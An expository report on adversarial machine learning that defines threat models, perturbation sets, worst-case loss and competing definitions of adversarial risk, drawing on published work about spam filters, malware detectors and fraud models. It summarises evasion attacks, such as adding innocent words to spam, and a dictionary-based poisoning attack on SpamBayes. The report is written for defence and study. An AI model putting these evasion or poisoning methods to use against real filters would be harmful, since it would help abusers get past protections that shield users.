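# Attack invariance and worst-case loss: making a training objective match its threat model

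## Training against an attacker: the basic ideas

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, and a learning program fits the rule to labeled examples. Ordinary training looks for the rule with the lowest average loss on those examples, where loss is a number that grows as the rule's answer gets worse. This works if future inputs come from the same source as the examples, but not if an attacker who profits from a wrong label can change the input. Robust learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such attackers. Its main idea is to specify in advance which changes the attacker may make, and then to train on the worst loss those changes could cause instead of the average loss on unaltered data.

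*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) traces research on the problem back more than two decades. (PAC, "probably approximately correct", is the standard theory of how much data a learner needs.) The problem got most of its attention after 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers could change their answers after alterations too small for a person to notice. Attacks on speech recognition and language models followed. Email spam is an older test case than any of these, and easier to follow.

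### A spam filter and its senders

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues trained a naive Bayes spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. This type of filter gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. On mail that no attacker had altered, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones, an overall error rate of about 3%.

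Dalvi and colleagues then simulated a sender who knew the weights and could add up to 20 words to each spam message. The filter missed all 481 spam messages. It still blocked only 2 legitimate messages, since the sender changed only the spam. A sender who could only swap up to 20 words per message for synonyms got 408 through.

The 3% figure was an accurate average over messages that senders had written without this filter in mind. Almost none of those messages were spam with twenty carefully chosen innocent words added at the end, so the filter's behaviour on such spam barely affected the average. Reversing any filter's answer on every message that never occurs in ordinary mail would leave its average loss unchanged.

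Choosing a filter by its average loss can also favor the one that is easier to fool. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which has the same form (word weights and a threshold) but picks its weights to predict the labels directly. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages. But an attacker who could send test messages and see which ones were blocked needed only 9 added words to get half of the blocked spam past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Fewer words were enough because a single word could count for more in the maximum entropy filter. On a scale where added words with a total weight of −1 would get the median blocked message past the filter, the most negative single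 weight was −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes.

The ranking depended on the attacker, though. Senders who could not test anything and chose words from public word counts needed 149 words against the maximum entropy filter and 112 against naive Bayes. So the filter with the lower average loss was safer against only one of the two kinds of sender, and its average loss could not be used to predict which.

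An obvious defense is to retrain on newer mail. After Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on edited messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the sender can then look for new words, and Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that filters retrain faster than senders search. Methods built for drifting data do not solve this problem because, as Dalvi and colleagues explain, they let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier.

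Their own remedy was a filter that works out how the sender would edit a message and corrects for it. Against a sender who adds words, it missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than the original filter had missed on untouched mail. This result applies only if the sender follows the predicted strategy. Lowd and Meek object that the method assumes an attacker who knows the filter completely, plans optimally, and has no idea that the filter is adjusting. Later tests give little reason to think the weakness has gone. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reviews experiments in which adding or substituting words sharply cut the accuracy of conventional filters, while obfuscated spellings did much less damage. A guarantee against every edit in some set, including edits nobody has predicted, needs a different kind of objective, and stating that objective requires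 some notation.

### Notation

An example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct label. A predictor $f$ maps an input to an answer $f(x)$. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the answer is. If examples come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the risk of $f$ is its expected loss:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the standard risk, or nominal performance. Nobody can compute it without knowing $\mathcal{D}$, so a learner uses the average loss on a finite sample as an estimate. The learner usually chooses a predictor from a fixed set called the hypothesis class, such as all networks of a given shape.

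For classification the loss that people care about is the 0-1 error, which is 1 if $f(x) \neq y$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the error rate. It is an awkward thing to minimise, because a small change to a filter's weights usually changes no answers at all, which leaves a training algorithm with no direction to move in. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that stands in for the error. Write $y = +1$ for spam and $y = -1$ for legitimate mail, and let $s(x)$ be the filter's score, with the threshold at zero. The logistic loss is then

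$$\ell(s(x), y) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)}\right),$$

which falls steadily as the score moves further onto the correct side. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter minimises this loss, plus a penalty on large weights.

The perturbation set $U(x)$ contains every input that the attacker may substitute for $x$. For the sender who adds words, if $x$ is spam, $U(x)$ contains $x$ and every message made by adding at most 20 words to it. If $x$ is legitimate, $U(x)$ contains only $x$, because spammers do not edit other people's mail. For images, Hanneke and Shaeiri give the usual choice, which is the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount $\rho$. If $U(x) = \{x\}$ for every input, there is no attacker and the problem reduces to ordinary learning.

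The set $U(x)$ is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and the order in which the attacker and defender act. The worst-case loss on an example is the largest loss at any point of $U(x)$. With the 0-1 error, an error at a single point in the set counts as a failure on the example. Adversarial risk, also called robust risk, is the expected value of this worst-case error over $\mathcal{D}$.

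So far the attacker has acted at test time, editing messages sent to a filter whose training is finished. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data instead. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes such an attack on the SpamBayes filter using messages that contained the words of an English dictionary. When the filter's owner correctly labelled these messages as spam and retrained on them, the filter began to count ordinary words as evidence of spam. Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter reject so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it.

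The two attacks call for separate defences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes them by what needs protecting, which is a fixed classifier in one case and the learning algorithm in the other. Training on edited test messages may harden a filter against such edits but still leave it vulnerable to a corrupted dataset. Removing suspicious training messages gives no guarantee about how the finished filter handles an edited message.

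### What attack invariance means

The phrase "attack invariance" has no settled meaning in the literature. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, apply it to image features that survive many types of attack. A network can extract these features and use them to reconstruct the clean image. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) treats invariance as a possible fault, because a network can fail to react to a change that alters the correct answer. In this report, attack invariance means that no permitted attack changes a stated quantity, or pushes it past a stated bound. The definition is incomplete without a named quantity, and there are three common choices.

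One is the prediction, which is invariant at $x$ if $f(z) = f(x)$ for every $z$ in $U(x)$. Some filters achieve this by construction. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) studies models whose weights cannot be negative. Adding a word to a message can then raise the spam score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Every spam message that the filter blocks therefore stays blocked whatever the sender adds, even if the sender knows which words look most innocent. However, the filter can no longer count any word as evidence that a message is legitimate, and it gives no protection against a sender who deletes or replaces words. An invariant prediction can also be wrong, as when a filter lets every spam message through.

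Another choice is the loss, which no permitted attack may push above some bound $c$:

$$\ell(f(z), y) \leq c \quad \text{for every } z \in U(x).$$

Suppose a spam message has score 1, the sender may add 20 words, and no word weighs less than −0.04. The score cannot fall below $1 - 20 \times 0.04 = 0.2$, so the logistic loss, which starts at 0.31, cannot rise above 0.60. A message with positive score stays blocked, so the prediction is also invariant, although the loss can nearly double. If the sender may add 30 words, the lowest possible score is −0.2 and the bound on the loss becomes 0.80. This bound is still valid, but it no longer guarantees a correct prediction, because the filter is correct only when the logistic loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69. Unlike an invariant prediction, a loss bound below that level guarantees correctness, because the loss depends on the true label.

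With poisoning, the quantity that must stay the same is the learned predictor. Let $A(S)$ be the predictor that a learning algorithm $A$ produces from a dataset $S$. The algorithm is invariant if $A(S') = A(S)$ for every dataset $S'$ the attacker could make from $S$. This is a strong requirement, so a guarantee may cover less, for example only that the predictor's answer on one particular input stays the same. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, SpamBayes fails even this weaker requirement.

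### What a sound learning procedure needs

A learning procedure is sound if its stated guarantee holds against every attack in the declared set, under stated assumptions. Five conditions must be met for training to achieve such a guarantee and for the guarantee to protect against a real test-time attacker.

1. The perturbation set contains the attacks that real attackers will use.
2. The answer that training demands at each point of the set is the right answer for that point.
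3. The worst-case loss that the procedure computes is no lower than the true one.
4. Minimising the surrogate loss leads to the classifier with the lowest worst-case 0-1 error.
5. Good performance on the training sample carries over to the population it came from.

No theorem can establish that the perturbation set contains the real attacks, or that the required answers are right. Those are claims about senders and readers, so someone has to check them empirically. Even a perturbation set learned from data is at best, in the words of *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), a "meaningful proxy" for the true one.

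A classifier can be proven to keep its prediction under every allowed change and still be wrong, if some of those changes alter the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes attacks on image classifiers that had proofs that small changes could not alter their predictions. The attacks used changes within the proven range that, according to human labellers, altered what the image showed. For example, an 8 might become a 3. The proofs were correct, and the classifiers kept giving the original answer, as they had been trained to, but that answer no longer matched the image.

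Errors in the computed worst case are harder to see. Most procedures search $U(x)$ for the worst point, and Zhao points out that a search can fail either because the model is robust or because the search missed the point that breaks it. A procedure that treats the largest loss it found as the maximum will therefore tend to underestimate the worst-case loss. The surrogate can also be a poor guide, since a predictor with a low worst-case logistic loss may not be the one that makes the fewest worst-case errors. A surrogate is adversarially consistent if driving its worst-case risk to its minimum also drives adversarial risk to its minimum.

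The natural way to generalize from a sample to the population is to pick the member of the hypothesis class with the fewest worst-case errors on the sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that this can fail even when some predictor in the class makes no worst-case errors. They also prove that a learner allowed to output a predictor outside the class needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

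Everything on the list assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the training data. Dalvi and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for the data that trained the first filter. If the attacker can reach the training data, the guarantee must cover the dataset too. This requires declaring a second set, containing every dataset the attacker could have produced from the clean one, and the stated bound must hold for the predictor learned from any of them. If the attacker can both poison the data and edit the message, the bound must hold for every combination of permitted dataset and permitted edit.

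## Writing down what the attacker can do

Training on the worst loss an attacker could cause requires first writing down what that attacker could do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats this statement as part of the defence, because without it, often no experiment could disprove the defence's claims. The paper asks for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and for a justification of any limit on the size of the attacker's changes. A defence meant for security should also describe a realistic attacker. Critics have to respect the statement too. If a defence claims to resist changes of up to 1.5 in one measure of distance, an attack that is small only in some other measure is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim.

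*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses much the same headings and adds the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in robots and similar systems, gives a practical reason for writing down what the attacker can do: attack success rates cannot be compared directly when they are measured under different threat models or for different attacker goals.

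### Goals, knowledge and turns

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a success. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates an untargeted attack, which succeeds if $f(z) \neq y$, from a targeted one, which succeeds only if $f(z) = t$ for a label $t$ that the attacker has chosen. The worst-case error for a targeted attack is therefore

$$\max_{z \in U(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(z) = t],$$

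where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This can never exceed the untargeted version, since every input that receives the wrong label $t$ is also an input with a wrong label. With two labels the two goals coincide, but the goal can still restrict which examples come under attack. Malware authors leave harmless programs alone, as spammers do legitimate mail, so $U(x) = \{x\}$ for those programs.

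The attacker's knowledge doesn't change $U(x)$, only how likely the attacker is to find the worst point in it. Labels for this knowledge range from "white-box" (complete knowledge of the model and its defences) to "no-box" (no knowledge and no direct access), but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that researchers have used the same label for different assumptions. The worst-case loss assumes an attacker who always finds the worst point, so a bound on it also holds for every attacker who knows less. Testing a defence only against attackers who know little gives no such guarantee. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule from cryptography that the defender should expect the method to become public.

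They do allow small secrets, as cryptographers allow secret keys, if the defender can easily replace the secret and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Adding one fixed random vector to every output fails this test, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one and read the vector off. Randomness drawn fresh for each input passes, and it changes the objective. If $r$ is the random draw and the attacker must commit before seeing it, the loss to control is

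$$\max_{z \in U(x)} \mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(f_r(z), y)\big] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{z \in U(x)} \ell(f_r(z), y)\Big].$$

The left-hand quantity is never larger, and how much smaller it is measures what the secret is worth.

The order of moves matters for a similar reason. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker who moves first, with a procedure that ignores the defender's model, defines a new distribution of inputs. The defender can then train on samples from it, as in ordinary learning. If the defender moves first, the attacker can fit the attack to the finished model, so the defender has to minimise the expected worst-case loss. Several methods for detecting attacks were published without making clear which of these games they were meant for, and other researchers then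 broke them with attacks adapted to the detector.

Limits on attempts and on computing time are harder to rely on. Random testing is a poor guide to what an attacker will find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion, but an attacker who knows the model doesn't search at random and may need only one attempt. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computing effort among the things a threat model should specify. That seems right, but a modest slowdown adds little protection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares two equally robust defences, one that takes an attacker one second to defeat and one that takes ten, and says the extra time doesn't make the second more robust.

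### Where the attacker starts

The notation $U(x)$ fits only an attacker who starts with some input $x$ and alters it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that many real attackers don't work this way, and they classify attacks by what the attacker may submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Needs a given starting input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that no person could detect | Yes | None that Gilmer and colleagues found convincing |
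| Any change that keeps the content | Yes | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade copyright detection |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | No | A disguised face at a guarded entrance |
| Any input that carries a required payload | No | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | No | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

If the attacker needs no starting input, the expectation over $\mathcal{D}$ drops out of the objective. Let $S$ be the set of inputs the attacker may submit, with correct label $y$. The loss is then $\max_{z \in S} \ell(f(z), y)$, so one error anywhere in $S$ counts as a complete failure. Hardly any classifier would pass, so it is more useful to ask how much work it takes to find an error.

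Several attackers may also work together. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) represents a threat model as a tuple of seven sets, covering the attacker's objectives, capabilities, knowledge and access, and defines an operation that combines the tuples of colluding attackers. If one attacker can add words to a message and another can change its headers, together they can send a message with both changes. The union of their perturbation sets leaves out this message because neither attacker could produce it alone.

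### Norm balls

Most research on images uses a perturbation set that takes one line to write. Treat the input as a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1, and let the attacker add a list of changes $\delta$ whose size is at most a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$U(x) = \{x + \delta : \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

This set is called a norm ball, and $p$ determines how size is measured. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any entry. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, and $\ell_0$ (not strictly a norm) counts how many entries changed.

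Take an image of four pixels, $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4)$, and two ways of changing it:

| Measure | $\delta = (0, 0.3, 0, -0.4)$ | $\delta = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| $\ell_0$ | 2 | 4 |

The two changes are equally large in $\ell_2$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 permits only the change that spreads over all four pixels, while an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.8 permits only the one that changes two. A defender who picks a norm is therefore choosing, perhaps without realizing it, which kind of change to defend against.

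Norm balls are popular because they are precise and easy to compute with. Anyone can check whether an attack stayed within the limit, and two defences tested with the same norm and the same $\varepsilon$ faced the same permitted changes. When a search step during training takes a change outside the permitted set, projection moves it to the nearest permitted point, which takes little computation for norm balls. For example, projecting $(0, 0.3, 0, -0.4)$ onto the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3 caps the magnitude of each entry at 0.3, which gives $(0, 0.3, 0, -0.3)$. Projecting it onto the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.25 halves every entry. Projecting it onto the $\ell_1$ ball of radius 0.5 reduces the magnitude of each nonzero entry by 0.1, which gives $(0, 0.2, 0, -0.3)$.

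### The dispute over norm balls

Gilmer and colleagues accept this but object that the set doesn't describe any real attacker. Small $\ell_p$ changes are a poor proxy for changes that people can't see. Shifting a picture of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount, although a viewer would hardly notice. Images at the same $\ell_2$ distance from an original can also range from nearly identical to obviously damaged, so no choice of $\varepsilon$ solves the problem. In 2018, they also could not find a real product whose attackers needed their changes to be invisible. The attacker in one popular motivating example makes subtle changes to a stop sign to fool self-driving cars, but could knock the sign over instead.

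Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defence that worked inside the ball would work outside it. The leading defence for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, had withstood many attacks using $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. They altered only background pixels, leaving each digit plainly legible, and the defended classifier had 0% robustness to the attack. Drawing a randomly oriented line across the image also fooled the classifier, and this attack required no knowledge of the model and a median of 6 queries. A larger $\varepsilon$ would not have helped, because a ball big enough to contain the background changes would also contain images of other digits.

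Their simplest attack changes nothing. The attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for one that the classifier gets wrong. Many published defences raised the error rate on unaltered data, which makes them more vulnerable to this attack than the undefended model. How much that matters depends on how often an attacker is present, which threat models rarely state. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs comes from an attacker, the defender's overall error is

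$$(1 - \pi)\,R_{\text{clean}}(f) + \pi\,R_{\text{adv}}(f),$$

where the two terms are the error rates on unaltered and attacked inputs. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defence beat the undefended model only if $\pi$ was at least 7.1%. The attacked error there came from a 10-step search, so a stronger search could move that figure.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls are "highly limited" and don't match real threats well. They defend them as a necessary test because a model that fails against small $\ell_p$ changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. Ian Goodfellow co-authored both papers, and in the earlier one he supports small-norm research as basic science with possible later uses in security. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) similarly argues that reliable $\ell_p$ robustness was still an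 open problem after a decade of work, but that researchers could at least measure their progress.

The argument from necessity holds only if the realistic attacker can make the small changes in the ball. It works for someone who uploads an image file, because they can set each pixel freely. It fails for malware, where most small changes to the list of numbers that the classifier reads correspond to no working program. Success inside the ball may also not carry over to other attacks. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reported that the best methods optimised the $\ell_p$ measure directly and did not seem to generalise to other threat models. A norm ball is therefore a reasonable test of whether a training method can solve the problem it was set, but that test is not enough if the aim is to protect a particular system. For images, researchers have tried to do better by using distances closer to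 human perception and sets of allowed changes learned from data. Other domains need different kinds of constraints.

### Programs that must still run

A malware detector converts a program $o$ into a feature vector $x = \varphi(o)$, for example a list recording which permissions and system calls the program contains. The attacker has to change the program, and usually there is no way to work backwards from a desired vector to a program that has it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore define the attack on the program itself, which they call the problem space. They ask for four things:

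- the transformations available to the attacker, such as adding code but not removing it
- the behaviour that must survive, which a suite of automated tests checks, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent
- plausibility, meaning that the result looks genuine to a human analyst
- robustness to preprocessing, meaning that steps such as removing dead code leave the altered program unchanged

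The perturbation set is everything that the available transformations can produce from $o$ and that meets the other three requirements. The defender can use the last requirement to shrink the set. For example, some earlier attacks added unused permissions to Android apps, and a tool that strips unused permissions undoes such an attack before the program reaches the classifier.

A change to a program also brings other changes with it. An attacker who adds a system call to make an app look harmless has to supply its parameters and import the code it depends on, and these additions show up as extra features. If the attacker wanted the change $\delta$, the classifier receives $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These features may help or hurt the attacker, who generally can't calculate them in advance.

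Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the program exists only if an attack on the feature vector exists, within the limits that the real constraints impose on features. The converse requires that the attacker can produce each permitted feature change with a valid transformation. A defender can therefore train on feature vectors and still be safe, provided the declared set contains every vector a real program could produce, side effects included. Such a set will also contain vectors that no program has, and the model may lose accuracy by defending against them. Capping the number of changed features is riskier, because malware authors have no reason to limit how many features they change.

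### Objects in front of a camera

A physical attacker controls the object but not the picture. Lighting, distance and angle vary after the attacker has finished, and a subtle pattern on a road sign may stop working when the car moves. If $v$ is a random viewing condition and $v(z)$ the resulting image of the altered object $z$, the attacker can achieve at most

$$\max_{z \in U(x)} \mathbb{E}_v\big[\mathbf{1}[f(v(z)) \neq y]\big].$$

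The maximum is outside the average because the attacker must use the same alteration for every view. A defender who doesn't trust the assumed distribution of views can also take the maximum over $v$, but this makes the objective more pessimistic.

Labels may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) surveys systems that plan by predicting how their surroundings will respond, and warns against judging an attack on them only by how visible it is. If a small change to the input reliably reverses the ranking of two plans and leads the system to violate a safety constraint, the loss should count that violation.

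### Fields with a price

Bank transactions and account records mix amounts, dates and categories, and distance means little for them. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether changing a payment from \$200 to \$201 is imperceptible, or changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone. Neither question has a sensible answer, and a fraudster wouldn't care. What limits the fraudster is money, so they replace distance with a cost $c(x, z)$ and define

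$$U(x) = \{z \text{ feasible} : c(x, z) \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

Suppose a new email domain costs \$1, a new device \$5 and a new type of payment card \$20. With a budget of \$10, the fraudster can change the email domain, the device or both, but not the card. An $\ell_0$ ball of radius 1 would allow the card change but forbid changing the email domain and device together. Costs can also depend on direction. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) gives raising and lowering a feature separate costs, since lowering one may make the attack less useful.

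A single budget for every transaction is still unrealistic, because a rational attacker wouldn't spend \$150 to steal \$100. Kireev and colleagues instead set the budget according to the attacker's gain. If a successful attack on $x$ brings in $g(x)$ and the attacker wants a profit of at least $\tau$, then $\varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau$, so training focuses more on protecting valuable transactions. In their experiments, defences that used one budget for all examples could make a model less robust against profit-seeking attackers, while defences built for profit-seeking attackers also worked against attackers with a fixed budget.

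The defender doesn't need to know the costs exactly. An estimate that is too low makes $U(x)$ too large, and a model that is robust on the larger set is also robust against the real attacker. Kireev and colleagues use this fact to make training practical, because searching through combinations of categories is slow. They encode each category as a one-hot vector and weight changes to it by the cost of the cheapest permitted switch. The resulting set is a weighted $\ell_1$ ball, which can be projected onto quickly. The weighted distance never exceeds the true cost, so the ball contains every change the attacker can afford.

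### A specification for the spam filter

"Senders may disguise spam" is a warning that nobody could train on. A more usable version is that a sender may add up to 20 words from a list $W$, may delete nothing, and has 100 attempts. For a spam message $x$, let $x \oplus w$ be the message with the words $w$ added. Then

$$U(x) = \{x \oplus w : w \text{ contains at most 20 words from } W\},$$

and legitimate mail stays unchanged, as before.

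With 1,000 words on the list, each spam message has about $5 \times 10^{41}$ permitted versions, counting only which words the sender adds and how often. That is too many to check one by one, but if the filter adds up word weights, the worst version is easy to find because it adds the words that the filter weights most strongly toward legitimate mail.

The 100 attempts don't appear in $U(x)$. They belong to the objective, and they turn out to be awkward to put there. Suppose the sender follows a strategy that produces messages $z_1, \dots, z_{100}$ from $U(x)$, choosing each after seeing what happened to the ones before. The strategy's success rate against a filter $f$ is

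$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \leq 100} \mathbf{1}[f(z_i) \neq y]\Big],$$

which is never higher than the adversarial risk. But if the defender prepares for the best possible strategy against $f$, the limit makes no difference, because some strategy happens to begin with the worst message. A limit on attempts only helps against a sender who is ignorant of the filter, and the statement doesn't give the sender's knowledge. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) finds the same gap in earlier frameworks for threat models, which did little harm while most researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything. Here the cautious choice is to ignore the limit and train on all of $U(x)$.

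It is also unclear whether the 100 attempts are all versions of one message. If they are, a filter that is correct on all of $U(x)$ blocks every one. If the sender can try 100 different spam messages, and the filter has a worst-case error on 1% of spam messages, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. If each account gets 100 attempts, a sender with ten accounts has 1,000.

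"Up to 20 words" is also ambiguous. Suppose the most innocent word has weight −0.04 and the next nineteen have −0.02 each. If the sender may repeat a word and the filter counts repetitions, the score can fall by 0.8, but if all the words must differ, it can fall by only 0.42. The threat model also has to specify which words are on the list, and whether the sender may put words in the subject line or in white text on a white background.

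The ban on deletions rules out misspelling, since changing a word removes the original. Gilmer and colleagues mention a filter designed to resist senders who misspelled typical spam words, because that was a common attack at the time. This specification excludes such senders, as well as those who write a message from scratch. It also leaves open whether the filter stays fixed. If the filter retrains on messages that users report, the sender's attempts become training data, and the specification would need a separate budget for them.

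## What counts as an error after a perturbation

A perturbation set contains the inputs an attacker can submit, but training also requires a correct label for each one. Spam with added words is obviously still spam, because it contains the same advertisement. The correct label for a perturbed image may not be obvious, since changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into an 8. If a classifier still outputs "3" for the changed image, whether that is an error depends on how we define error.

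*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare the prediction on the perturbed input with. In the table, $c(x)$ is the true label of $x$. An attack on $x$ succeeds if some $z$ in $U(x)$ meets the condition listed, and the risk is the probability that an attack on a random input succeeds.

| Definition | Condition for a successful attack |
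|---|---|
| Error region | $f(z) \neq c(z)$ |
| Corrupted instance | $f(z) \neq c(x)$ |
| Prediction change | $f(z) \neq f(x)$ |

The error region is the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong, and the attacker tries to push $x$ into it. The corrupted-instance definition treats $z$ as a damaged copy of $x$, so the classifier is correct on $z$ only if it predicts the label of $x$. Adversarial risk, defined earlier with a fixed label $y$, is the corrupted-instance risk.

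If no permitted change alters the true label, then $c(z) = c(x)$ and the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition truth proximity. If the classifier labels the original $x$ correctly, which they call initial correctness, then $f(x) = c(x)$ and the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions agree. All three definitions agree when both conditions hold. If human judgement defines the true label, images altered too slightly for a person to notice satisfy truth proximity, so the choice of definition matters only where the classifier mislabelled the original image.

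### A perfect classifier with positive risk

Let $x$ be uniform on $[-1, 1]$, let the true label be the sign of $x$, and let the attacker move $x$ by up to 0.1. A classifier that outputs the sign of its input is right everywhere, so its error-region risk is 0. But if $x$ lies within 0.1 of zero, the attacker can move it across zero, and the prediction then changes and no longer matches the original label. These inputs occupy 0.2 of the interval's total length of 2, so the other two risks are both 0.1.

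Two worse classifiers make useful comparisons. One puts its threshold at 0.05 instead of 0, and the other always answers +1.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error region | Corrupted instance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Threshold at 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always +1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 |

The corrupted-instance risk is 0.1 for every threshold from −0.1 to 0.1. Moving the threshold to 0.05 makes more positive inputs vulnerable (up to 0.15) and reduces the number of vulnerable negative ones (down to −0.05) by the same amount. Minimising this risk therefore doesn't favour the right threshold over others in that range. Minimising the prediction-change risk is worse, because it favours the classifier that ignores its input.

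Only the error-region risk singles out the perfect classifier, but it can be high even for a classifier that is nearly right. A threshold of 0.001 has a risk slightly above 0.1, because the attacker can push any nearby input into the tiny region of errors. This effect is severe in high dimensions. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs made of $n$ random bits and prove that, for large $n$, an attacker who flips about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise the error-region risk of any classifier from 1% to 50%. With 10,000 bits, that means flipping about 117. The proof assumes that the bits are uniformly random, and Diochnos and colleagues say that it doesn't cover images.

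### Failing to change an answer

The choice of definition can also change how hard an attack is. Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1. They measure robustness as the average number of bits an attacker must flip to succeed. Let $|f|$ be the length of the learned list and $|c|$ the length of the true one.

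Under the prediction-change definition, robustness is exactly $|f|/2 + 2^{-|f|}$. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker must flip every listed bit that is 0, which on average is half of the listed bits. If all the listed bits are already 1, a single flip changes the prediction. Corrupted-instance robustness also grows with $|f|$ and lies between $|f|/4$ and $|f| + 1/2$. Error-region robustness is infinite if the learned rule is exactly right. Otherwise, it depends on the length of the shorter of the two lists and lies between $\min(|f|, |c|)/16$ and $1 + \min(|f|, |c|)$.

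In their experiments on 100-bit inputs, a standard learning algorithm started with a list of all 100 bits and removed any bit that was 0 in an example with label 1. When the true list had 20 bits or more, examples with label 1 were so rare (about one in a million for a list of 20) that the training set almost never contained any, and the algorithm kept all 100 bits. Attacking the resulting classifier took about 50 flips under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions, but only about half the length of the true list ($|c|/2$) under the error-region definition, or 10 flips for a list of 20.

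Those 10 flips set all the bits on the true list to 1, so the right answer becomes 1 while the classifier still outputs 0. The other two definitions miss this failure because they count an attack as successful only when the prediction differs from an old answer, whereas here the prediction is wrong because it stayed the same.

### Which definition to use

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the error-region definition "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball". They prefer "exact in the ball" because they think an attacker's power should come from inputs where the classifier and the truth differ. The corrupted-instance definition can count even the correct rule as wrong. Suppose the label records whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label,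 so the correct rule has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 against an attacker who can flip a single bit.

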